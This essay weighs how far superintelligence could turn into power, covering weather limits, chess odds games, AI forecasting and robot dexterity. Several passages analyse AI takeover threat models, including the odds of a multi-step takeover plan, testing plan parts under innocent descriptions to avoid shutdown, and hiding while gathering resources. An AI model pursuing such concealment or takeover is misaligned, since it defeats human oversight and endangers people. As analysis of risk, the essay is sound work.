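Weather is the best case for prediction because the physics is well understood, satellites and ground stations measure the atmosphere constantly, and forecasters find out every day whether they were right. It is also a good test of how much a better method can improve predictions of a chaotic system.

In 1966 the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error one-seventh of the largest tolerable size reaches that size in two weeks. Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, argued in 1969 that better instruments could never extend forecasts much further. Small eddies change faster than large storms, so smaller errors double faster. Each improvement in measurement therefore adds less forecasting time than the last, and there is a fixed limit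 to how far ahead forecasts can reach, however small the starting error.

Later studies raised the estimate a little. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) reviews several of them. One found that starting errors ten times smaller than today's would extend forecast skill outside the tropics to about 15 days. Experiments with nearly perfect starting data extended it to 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. Averages over many forecasts have some skill for up to about 23 days, well beyond the ten days after which Heninger and Johnson call weather simulations useless.

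AI models have so far extended practical weather forecasts by about a day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing AI forecasts in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the AI system is more accurate than the centre's physics-based model on most variables, with errors 5 to 15 per cent lower at ranges of up to 15 days. Its better rain forecasts give up to one extra day of warning. It also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better, but tends to underestimate their strength.

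NOAA, the American weather agency, now runs AI models too, including one that produces an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts that together indicate how uncertain the outlook is. *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (insideHPC, 2025) reports that in early results, this ensemble's forecasts stayed useful 18 to 24 hours longer than those of the agency's older ensemble, and a hybrid of the two did better than either. This is fast progress, since weather services gained only about a day of useful forecast per decade before AI, but the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted is still where theory puts it.

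Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, from 732 starting times in 2020. After each run, they compared the forecast with the actual weather, traced the error back through the model to the starting data, adjusted that data slightly, and ran the model again. They claim that the adjustments cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent and kept forecasts practically useful for 27.5 days.

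Vonich and Hakim made these adjustments in hindsight, knowing what weather had followed. They say nobody knows whether a forecaster could find such starting data in time to use them. GraphCast also worked on a grid of one degree, about 110 km at the equator, so it left out the small-scale weather in which errors grow fastest. When the researchers gave the adjusted data to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, its forecasts improved by at most 21 per cent. If the adjustments had simply made the data more accurate, the second model should have improved far more.

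In a follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting data alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, again in hindsight. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so we can't tell from a good fit to past weather whether the starting data or the model was at fault. In a further test, they accepted a change to the data only if it improved both models' forecasts, and the two models' forecasts then improved almost equally. This may be a way to get better measurements of the atmosphere, but it doesn't show that any forecaster, however intelligent, could predict the weather a month ahead.

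### The falling apple

A forecaster also has to know the laws that a system follows, and a superintelligence might learn them from much less evidence than people need. The best-known version of this idea is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Yudkowsky about a world of very clever humans who see stars flicker in a pattern, one bit per second. After six weeks they have about four million bits, which form a single picture. The next picture comes ten years later. By the third, their physicists have worked out most of the laws of the universe that the pictures come from.

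Yudkowsky then claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. He adds that it would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's older theory, but that the AI would be considering it directly. He grants that learning has a theoretical limit, since one bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, but he argues that humans are nowhere near it. He would also bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to using its data with full efficiency.

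AIXI's weights make the claim more exact. If K is a theory's length in bits, then after data D the odds between general relativity (GR) and Newton's theory (N) are

P(GR | D) / P(N | D) = 2^(−(K_GR − K_N)) × P(D | GR) / P(D | N).

An uncompressed webcam frame can hold seven million bits, far more than it takes to write down either theory. But between the first and third frames of an ordinary video, an apple falls about 2 cm, and over that distance the theories' predictions differ by something like 10⁻¹¹ metres, less than the width of an atom. If both theories predict the same frames, the last fraction equals one, and the data don't favour either theory. If general relativity also takes 100 bits more to write down, then however good the reasoner is, it remains 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable than Newton's theory.

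The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argues in *could a superintelligence deduce* that the frames wouldn't even lead to Newton's theory, because many other explanations fit them. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object some 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture, which makes it look far-fetched. If the video shows two apples, they fall side by side without appearing to attract each other, which seems to count against Newton.

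Two apples do attract each other, but no webcam could detect it. If they weigh 100 grams each and sit half a metre apart, the force is about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each apple roughly a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a distance about ten times smaller, apparently by mistake, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A light breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of force in the 1790s, but he had to build an apparatus with heavy lead balls and shield it from draughts. Astronomers needed observations of Mercury's orbit and of starlight bending near the Sun to choose between Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity.

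titotal ends with a trick. The apple and grass in the essay's pictures are computer graphics, and the programs that drew them contain neither theory of gravity. A superintelligence that confidently inferred general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world the pictures came from.

Much of this criticism doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's exact words, because he claimed only that the theory would be on the AI's list. Having the right theory on its list would still help the AI, because it would know which measurement to make next, while a human physicist might take decades to think of that measurement. But the AI would need the result of the measurement to build anything that depends on the theory being true.

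As titotal admits, no real AI would be so short of data. Today's models learn from a large share of everything people have published, including the results of centuries of experiments. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that learned to predict the shapes of proteins, is a better guide than the apple example. By training on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century, it found patterns that biologists had missed. A superintelligence might find a great deal more in existing data, but how much is unknown and will vary by field.

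### Waiting for experiments

When existing data run out, an AI has to collect more. A simulation can replace an experiment if the programmer knows the relevant laws and the starting state and has enough computing power. Engineers usually have all three for a bridge. But a simulation only works out the consequences of what the programmer put in. The physicists who designed the hydrogen bomb for the 1954 Castle Bravo test expected about 6 megatons because they assumed that lithium-7, one ingredient of the fuel, would contribute almost nothing. It reacted, and the bomb released 15 megatons. Faster calculation from the same assumption would have given the same wrong answer, though a more careful designer might have thought to test lithium-7 first.

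Real experiments take as long as the things they study. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day, and nobody can learn in a week whether a drug still works after a year. An AI that thought ten thousand times faster than a person could do 27 years of human thinking during a one-day experiment. But if a tenth of a research project is spent waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thought can make the project only ten times faster. If the AI also needed only a tenth as many experiments, as MIRI expects, the project could go a hundred times faster. After a certain point, an AI gains more by choosing its experiments well than by thinking faster.

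The first Covid vaccines are evidence for both sides. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and that design worked. Approval took another eleven months, mostly because trials had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the disease. So a design can be right the first time, but years of research on related viruses helped, and only the trials could establish that the vaccine worked.

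An AI may have to attempt a takeover without rehearsing the whole plan, because people may shut it down if an open attempt fails. If a plan has twenty steps, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of working, the chance that all twenty succeed is 36 per cent. If the AI prepared three such plans at once, as in MIRI's scenario, and the plans were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 74 per cent. Real plans would be less independent, because one mistaken belief about biology or people could ruin all three, and the failure of one might expose the rest.

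An AI could get around this by testing parts of a plan separately, under an innocent description, and by using methods that people have already shown to work. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima worked without a full test because its designers had used a simple mechanism and had measured uranium's behaviour in many smaller experiments. Even in Yudkowsky's story, the humans escape from their universe only after reading the aliens' physics papers. They then design molecular machines by simulation and trick an alien into mixing the ingredients, and everything works at the first attempt. Yudkowsky described a very similar plan for an AI fourteen years later in *AGI Ruin*.

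The need for experiments is a serious objection to takeover plans in which new technology has to work in secret and without full trials. It is a much weaker objection to AI 2027, where the AI systems have years to prepare and governments give them factories, laboratories and permission to use them.

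## How much power does greater intelligence bring?

A system's capability is what it can do when it has a task and the means to carry it out. Its power, or ability to change the world as it wishes, also depends on money, access, equipment and allies. The AI systems in AI 2027 would be much weaker, however intelligent they were, without the authority, laboratories and factories that officials give them.

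### Why capability might not become power

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that power matters and that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. By "normal" they mean that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously, and not something like a separate species. Humans became powerful by using tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to use AI too, so they see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people who work with AI. Their later guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes a long causal chain between a gain in capability and its effect on society, because AI does good or harm only when somebody deploys it. Kalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that if capability doesn't turn into power by itself, institutions and regulators can act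 between the two to make AI safer.

They also made the testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple software. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee uses historical examples to make this case in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped build the atomic bomb and Alan Turing helped break German codes, but none of them gained much political power. Their ideas were useful only because governments could pay for uranium plants and intercept enemy radio traffic, and less brilliant politicians stayed in control. Lee expects a rogue AI to be in a similar position, facing governments and companies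 that already own what it needs.

Although these scientists weren't trying to take over, Szilard did try to influence how the bomb was used. In July 1945 he and about seventy colleagues signed a petition to President Truman, who apparently never saw it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the same project, had far more effect by passing the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. He was a very good physicist, but he owed his influence to his access to the documents. An AI that worked inside thousands of organisations would have a great deal of access, so Lee's examples are most reassuring about an AI that people give little access.

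### Returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in October 2024 that people should discuss the "marginal returns to intelligence" and ask "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, opens a paper on AI with this passage.

Amodei named five factors that limit what greater intelligence can achieve, and *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive simulator, summarises them. Experiments take time. Some problems need data that nobody yet has, and some systems are too complex to predict well. People may resist a change or have a legal right to be consulted, and the laws of physics cannot be broken. Amodei expected these factors to hold AI back most at first, and less as it found ways around them. He guessed that even millions of AI copies working at the level of the best scientists would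 make biology advance about ten times faster than now. That would be extraordinary, but much slower than MIRI's starting figure of two hundred years of progress a week.

Kording, in *Intelligence saturation*, reaches a stricter conclusion with a standard model from economics. Output Y depends on intelligence I and physical capacity P:

Y = [aI^ρ + (1 − a)P^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where a is the weight on intelligence and ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is negative, each input needs the other. For example, with a = ½ and ρ = −1 the formula becomes 2IP/(I + P). If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Ten times the intelligence raises it to 1.8, and infinite intelligence raises it only to 2. Kording's examples include factories, where a better controller still needs robots to control, and medicine, where new treatments need trials on patients.

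The conclusion depends on ρ being negative and P growing slowly. If ρ were positive, output would keep rising with intelligence alone. An AI seeking power would also use its intelligence to acquire more physical capacity, by earning money or recruiting people. Even a limited advantage in output may be enough for total victory, for example if one of two otherwise equal armies gets 1.8 times as much from its equipment.

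François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Noahpinion quotes, goes further and suggests that intelligence itself has a ceiling. He thinks of intelligence as how efficiently a mind turns information into skill. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, where improvements become slight beyond some point. He grants that individual humans haven't reached that point.

Drug development is a good example of low returns to greater intelligence. In 2019 Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to design drugs, began looking for a treatment for a fatal lung disease. It found a promising molecule, now called rentosertib, in about 18 months instead of the more usual four years. Human trials began in late 2021, and results from a 71-patient trial came out in June 2025, with larger trials still to come. If an ordinary drug takes twelve years, including four for design, cutting design to 18 months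 shortens the whole process by only a fifth, and even instant design would shorten it by only a third.

About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so a more intelligent AI could also reduce the number of failed trials by choosing better candidates, even if each trial took as long as before. Some of the delay exists only because society requires proof that medicines are safe. A rogue AI wouldn't seek regulatory approval, so the example probably overstates how much the outside world would slow it down.

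### Chimpanzees and conquistadors

People who expect high returns to intelligence often compare humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are stronger, and a human brain is only about three times as large as theirs. Yet there are about eight billion humans and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, whose survival now depends on what people decide. No chimpanzee could have foreseen how this would happen. According to this argument, humans would be in the same position relative to a superintelligence.

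Our species is around 300,000 years old and was rare for most of that time. When farming and cities appeared, the stock of knowledge that people passed on grew, but their brains didn't. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children. The groups did about equally well at tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but the children were much better at learning from others. Even adults can be helpless without the right knowledge. The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861, in a place where the Yandruwandha people lived well, partly because they didn't know how to prepare a local plant properly.

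The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is evidence that intelligence brings great power when many individuals share what they learn over a long time. AI systems could do this well, since they start with much of humanity's written knowledge and can copy what they learn to one another. But humans have that knowledge too. People could study an AI's inventions and use other AI systems against it, whereas a chimpanzee can't read a physics textbook or ask a human engineer for help.

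The Spanish conquest of Mexico is another favourite example. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 600 men, and two years later Tenochtitlan, the capital of an empire of several million people, had fallen. In 2020, five years before AI 2027, Kokotajlo used this conquest and others as precedents for AI takeover. The Spaniards had steel, horses and cannon, but these weren't enough alone. In June 1520 the Mexica, who ruled the empire, drove them out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds. The survivors found shelter in Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state that had fought the empire for decades. Smallpox then reached the capital and killed a large part of its population, including the new emperor. When Cortés returned to besiege the city, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, perhaps more than 100,000.

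A theory by the engineer Frederick Lanchester helps explain why he needed them. Lanchester showed in 1916 that if every soldier can shoot at any enemy, a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. A force outnumbered ten to one then needs soldiers a hundred times as effective as the enemy's to fight to a draw. In hand-to-hand fighting, where each soldier faces one opponent at a time, they need to be only ten times as effective. In both cases, a tiny force does better to find allies than to rely on its weapons.

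Europeans sometimes conquered without the help of disease. In 1511 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque took Malacca, a rich port in what is now Malaysia, with roughly 1,200 men and no epidemic. But he conquered a port that his ships could supply, not a large inland empire. None of these conquests show how much power greater intelligence brings, because the Europeans weren't more intelligent than the people they defeated. They had better weapons and exploited local quarrels. An AI could try to do the same, but it would need better weapons or human factions that expected to gain from helping it.

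The dispute between the policy analyst Dean Ball and his critics shows that the intelligence needed for a takeover depends on how much control AI already has. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that even a misaligned AI without safeguards would fail to take over, because the attempt involves too many steps that require capital and dealings with unpredictable systems. His critics reply that AI wouldn't need to be vastly more intelligent than humans, since species have driven others to extinction without such an advantage. They also describe a future with a billion robots, in which AI runs armies, biological laboratories, the media and nearly all jobs. A takeover in that world might not require superintelligence. Ball has since acknowledged catastrophic risks from AI, though he still considers extinction highly unlikely.

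His critics may be right about such a future, but the AI in it has power because people gave it power. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree that AI systems become powerful this way, but they disagree with the critics about whether people will allow it.

### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players have long measured how much skill can make up for fewer resources by playing at "odds", where the stronger player starts without a piece. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* used this custom to argue that superintelligence wouldn't be omnipotent. It put the program AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and estimated that starting without its queen would lower that by about 2,000 points, so a grandmaster rated 2500 would easily beat it.

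titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried the experiment as an amateur with an estimated rating of 1100, playing against Stockfish 14, which is rated around 3550. With equal pieces, titotal would expect to win about once in 1.3 million games. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten by avoiding big mistakes and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. A missing rook was too small an advantage for titotal, who lost about 20 games before getting a draw and needed another 30 or so for a first win.

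Stockfish, however, isn't designed to play from behind. Developers working with the open-source program Leela Chess Zero have trained versions of it to do this, using practice games against software that imitates human players. These versions avoid exchanges and steer towards positions in which people tend to go wrong. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports the best test at slow speed, held in November 2025. Leela played 31 games without a rook against players rated between 1900 and 2463, with an average of 2166. Each human had 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds per move, and could win prize money. Leela played quickly on a single graphics card, with up to a dozen games running at once.

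It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, which is 22 points out of 31. Under the standard rating formula, a player who scores a fraction s of the points performs

400 log₁₀(s/(1 − s))

rating points above the average opponent. Here that is 400 log₁₀(22/9), or 155, so Leela performed at 2166 + 155 = 2321. The international federation awards its FIDE Master title at 2300. The missing rook had cost Leela something like 1,200 points, but it was still too strong for most of the people it played. Nobody beat it without at least 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by Stockfish.

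People do much worse with less time. In fast games, with three minutes each plus two seconds per move, Leela played without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top fifty, whose average rating was 2714. It won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, a performance rating of 2909, which is almost 600 points higher than in the slow games. Over 60 moves, the slow format gives a person 120 minutes to think, 24 times the 5 minutes in the fast one. The 600-point difference is only an estimate, because the two groups of opponents were very different and many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers who may have been stronger than their ratings.

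*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports three matches between the chess program Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players alive. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a contest in which Leela started without its queen and its opponents were missing only a knight.

| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
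| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes each) | Leela won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds per move | Leela won 9½–4½ |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (about a minute each) | Drawn match |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second per move | Xiong won 20–14 |
| Rook | 17 players, average 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds per move | Leela won 22–9 |

Xiong was the only player to come out ahead in the queen-for-knight contest, although grandmasters and international masters, the next rank down, played more than 400 games at that speed. The organisers first allowed three minutes with no extra time, or a rough equivalent. After 300 games, Leela had scored over 86 per cent against the strong players, and the organisers then added a second per move. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the change gave the winner over a minute more. Leela's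 performance was more than 100 points lower in these games, though by then the players also had more practice.

The old prediction about the missing queen was therefore badly wrong for fast chess. If playing without a queen reduced the program's rating to 1500, a grandmaster rated 2500 would score 99.7 per cent against it. But a person needs a rating of perhaps 2350, almost international master level, to break even with the program, so the grandmaster would score about 70 per cent. The prediction may still be roughly right for slow games, where the extra time helps the player with more pieces.

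*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that results from ordinary online games make Leela look stronger than it is. People who start winning tend to move on to a harder challenge, while losers keep playing, and many people copy Leela's fast pace. Jerusalem largely avoided these problems by offering prizes and a fixed schedule.

### From the chessboard to a real conflict

The chess results refute both the idea that more resources always beat more skill and the idea that a sufficiently intelligent player can overcome any disadvantage. titotal accepts that secrecy, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict, but points out that the AI's disadvantage could also be far greater than a missing queen. If people caught a rogue AI early, it might face every army in the world while still depending on humans for its electricity.

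An AI might avoid that position by hiding until it had gathered more resources, which a chess player can't do. But Leela learned to trick people into mistakes by playing an enormous number of practice games, and an AI couldn't rehearse a whole takeover that way.

Time also matters. In chess, people did much better when they could think for longer, and a conflict that lasted years would give them time to consult experts and correct mistakes. An AI that thought thousands of times faster would have the greatest advantage in a fast-moving event such as a cyberattack, where defenders might have only minutes to respond.

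Chess rules also forbid the most obvious defence. Lee points out in Understanding AI that anyone can compete with a chess program by running a copy of it and playing the moves it recommends. This gives about an even chance with equal pieces, and should nearly always win with an extra rook. Windows on Theory, a computer science blog, similarly argues that people in a conflict with AI would use every tool they had, including AI tools. Lee expects rival companies to match any leading system within months, so the contest would be between the best AI and humans advised by the second best. This defence depends on the second-best AI being nearly as capable and giving its users honest advice.

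### Forecasting

Forecasting is a direct test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The humans for AI to beat are superforecasters, whose past predictions rank them among the world's best. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

For a while, results seemed to support the prediction. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly contests between professional forecasters and AI systems on the website Metaculus, from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The professionals led in all four, by a statistically clear margin in three of them, and their lead was largest in the last.

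AI has since probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. Models tested on ForecastBench estimate the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have seen the answers in their training data, as Epoch AI explains. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the rest from databases of prices, conflicts and economic statistics. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others finished second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports.

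Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems' forecasts with ones that humans made in 2024. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. The Metaculus Cup avoids this problem because humans and AI systems compete at the same time. But in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies warns that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. He finds AI's judgment generally worse than a person's, but an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. One system read election results in Amharic to answer a single question about Ethiopia.

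*AI is not normal technology* counts forecasting among Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions that events are proving wrong. That seems premature, because matching the best humans isn't a meaningful lead over them, and nobody has run a strict test against a team of superforecasters who use AI. But top forecasters already use AI to find information, so the winners of the Metaculus Cup probably beat some AI-assisted humans. The trend is against Narayanan and Kapoor, though the gap is still small, as they predicted.

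It is harder to say how much better forecasting could get. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, sports betting markets improve on simple guessing by 0.04, while professional forecasters on Metaculus, who mostly answer questions about world politics, improve on it by 0.13. The essay predicts further gains of ordinary size rather than miracles.

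*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found another sign that the remaining gains in forecasting are hard to get. For its market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which is already a good prediction. Of 527 human and AI forecasters, 442 did worse than if they had copied the price, and none reliably did better. An AI with no more than today's forecasting skill would therefore have little advantage over a group of well-informed people with money at stake.

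Small advantages can still earn a lot of money. FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the Cup, made 6 per cent in about three months by betting $100,000 on a prediction market. A developer at another forecasting company turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, though luck may have played a large part, since that was one of the best returns in the market's history. Large bets also move the price against the bettor, which limits how much this method can earn.

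Forecasting contests also leave out the questions that someone planning a takeover would most need to answer, such as what would happen if a particular official received a bribe or a power station failed on a particular night. These are conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. In late 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. The institute's experts thought AI had since improved but was still behind the best superforecasters, and they were preparing a new test to measure the gap.

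## Would a superintelligence have superhuman physical strength?

An AI is a program, and making it more intelligent doesn't make it physically stronger, so the assumption that a superintelligence would be physically strong is mistaken if taken literally. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as ten million labourers could supply, at about 100 watts each in steady work, but nearly all of that power turns into heat and none is used to lift anything. An AI is only as strong as the machines it controls, and somebody has to build those machines, power them and connect them to it.

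### Mueller's argument

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, thinks takeover stories skip the step from intelligence to physical power. He calls this mistake a fallacy of omnipotence in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) summarises an earlier version, which names three linked fallacies: that a machine could have general intelligence of the human kind, that it would have humanlike goals and a wish to survive, and that superior calculation would bring unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions.

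Mueller argues that an AI would have to act in a great many places to threaten humanity as a whole, so it would need effectors on a huge scale. The effectors would need energy, supplies, and protection from people who wanted to stop them. Calculation alone provides none of these things, so an AI could reason far better than any person and still be no threat to the species.

The published scenarios claim only that an AI could find a way to gain physical power, as the systems in AI 2027 do, not that superintelligence brings it automatically. The AI would not need physical strength of its own, just as a dictator can command an army without being strong.

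This reply shows that Mueller's word "unlimited" is too strong, since a takeover needs only enough control to win and keep power. But any path to power still has to meet every requirement on his list. An AI that controlled one excellent robot would lack scale, and an AI with a million robots would have to keep them charged while people tried to cut off the electricity. How hard these requirements are to meet depends on which machines exist and who commands them.

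### Strength

Physical power has at least six parts. Strength is the force a machine can exert, and dexterity is its skill at handling objects, especially unfamiliar ones. Endurance is how long it can work before it must recharge, and reliability is how often it finishes a task without help. Physical power also depends on the number of machines and on the supply of electricity, spare parts and repairs that keeps them running.

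Machines overtook people in strength three centuries ago. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped water from a coal mine with the power of about five horses. Today, FANUC says an industrial robot arm in its *M-2000 Series* can lift 2,300 kg, enough to pick up a car, and buyers can easily check that figure. The heaviest deadlift by a person is a little over 500 kg. The robot arm weighs 11 tonnes and stands on a fixed base, so it can't reach anyone more than 3.7 metres away.

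Some very strong machines also move by themselves. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI of what robots could do in February 2026, reports that Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of self-driving trucks in remote mines. Amazon's Proteus, a flat wheeled robot, carries up to 400 kg across warehouse floors.

Humanoid robots, the kind people usually picture in a robot uprising, are much weaker. Unitree, a Chinese company, says each arm of its popular G1 model can carry about 2 kg. Boston Dynamics says its much larger Atlas can lift 50 kg, which many adults can also do.

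### Dexterity

Robots are much further behind people in dexterity. Rivière and Denain assessed fourteen tasks and found that companies already used robots to pick mixed goods in warehouses. Roboticists told them that such robots succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. But assembling flat-pack furniture was still at the earliest stage of research. In the closest demonstration, a robot at Berkeley held one type of plank in position while a person drove in all the screws. They found that the main obstacle was robots' limited ability to handle objects, places and tasks they hadn't trained on.

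A widely repeated figure for robots' success at household tasks comes from a simulation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from a Stanford University institute, states that robots succeed in only 12 per cent of "real household tasks", compared with 89.4 per cent on a simulated benchmark called RLBench. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the lower figure to BEHAVIOR-1K, another benchmark, on which the best team fully completed 12.4 per cent of tasks. BEHAVIOR-1K is also simulated. Stanford HAI's *BEHAVIOR Challenge Charts the Way Forward for Domestic Robotics* describes a contest in which teams direct a robot through 50 chores, such as making toast or setting a table, in a virtual home. The two figures are therefore better evidence of the difficulty of long chores than of the gap between simulation and reality.

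Newer evidence suggests that general intelligence can supply much of the missing dexterity. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji et al., November 2026) describes work at Apple that connected general-purpose AI models to robots. The model receives camera images, writes code that moves the arm, checks the result and tries again. It gets no training on the task, no demonstrations and no ready-made skills for grasping or pushing. The researchers compared it with two leading models built specifically for robots, on twelve tabletop tasks with nine trials each.

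| Model controlling the arm | Successes in 108 trials | Average time per success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model | 104 | 280 seconds |
| FLUX 3 Action, built for robots | 49 | 44 seconds |
| π0.5, built for robots | 30 | 62 seconds |

Some of the general model's solutions were inventive. In one task it had to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl lay upside down on a bin and was too wide to grip. The model slid the plate against the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate. When a mustard bottle was out of reach, the model used a wooden spoon to tip it towards the arm.

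The general model had a slight advantage in the comparison because only it could clear the error and continue when the arm hit something too hard and stopped. Without this ability, it succeeded in 94 trials, still almost twice as many as the better of its rivals. Apple's researchers also chose the tasks. *X2Real* (2026), which introduces a simulation benchmark for robots, warns that differences in hardware, surroundings and test rules make results from different laboratories hard to reproduce. Apple's system also completed 48 of 50 attempts at BEHAVIOR-1K chores, but it tried only two chores, while the contest has fifty.

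These experiments also measure the returns to intelligence unusually directly, because the researchers could change the model while keeping the robot the same. On a set of 120 simulated tasks, the older Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 35 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeded 83 per cent of the time. But a better model couldn't fully make up for the gripper's limits. Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed in 173 of 1,200 attempts at the same tasks, and in 77 of those failures the gripper couldn't handle the object's shape or weight.

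Robots can also share skills in a way that people can't, because what one robot learns can be saved as files and copied to any number of others. Bagherieh and colleagues let Opus 5.5 practise with a simulated two-armed robot and keep notes and code for later attempts, which raised its success rate from 26 to 84 per cent. A weaker model, Haiku 5.5, reached only 20 per cent through its own practice, but 43 per cent when it used Opus's notes.

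Apple's researchers accept that their system isn't practical yet, because the robot spends three-quarters of its time waiting for the model. When the general model put a Rubik's cube beside a bowl, the arm moved for 22 seconds, about as long as rival systems took for the whole task, but the model needed another 72 seconds of processing. That is much slower than the thinking MIRI imagines, but faster models would remove most of the delay without any change to the arm.

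### Endurance and reliability

Batteries limit how long almost all mobile robots can run. According to Rivière and Denain, the best four-legged robots last two hours between charges. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and rough ground. Unitree claims that its G1 humanoid runs for about two hours, and Boston Dynamics claims about four for its Atlas humanoid, which can change its own battery.

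People have a large advantage over robots in energy storage. A kilogram of body fat stores about 9 kilowatt-hours, some forty times as much as a kilogram of lithium battery. Muscles waste about three-quarters of that energy and electric motors waste much less, so the practical advantage is closer to ten to one. A superintelligence might invent a better battery, but it could make an existing one last longer only by moving the robot more efficiently.

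A robot with a power cable can work nearly all day, which partly makes up for being slow. The work that a group of robots completes in a day is roughly

W = N × r × h × p,

where N is the number of robots, r is their speed compared with a person's, h is the hours they work and p is the fraction of tasks that succeed. Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people but could work 20 hours a day. With a success rate of 95 per cent, a robot at a third of human speed does 20 × 0.95 / 3, or about 6.3, hours' worth of human work. That is not far short of an eight-hour shift. At a tenth of human speed it does only 1.9 hours' worth.

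The formula treats a failure as lost time, but someone often has to clear up a real failure. In one of the best results in the review, a robot from the company DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help and got 99.4 per cent of them right. Rivière and Denain put its speed at roughly 60 per cent of a person's, which looks generous because the robot took about 100 seconds per napkin.

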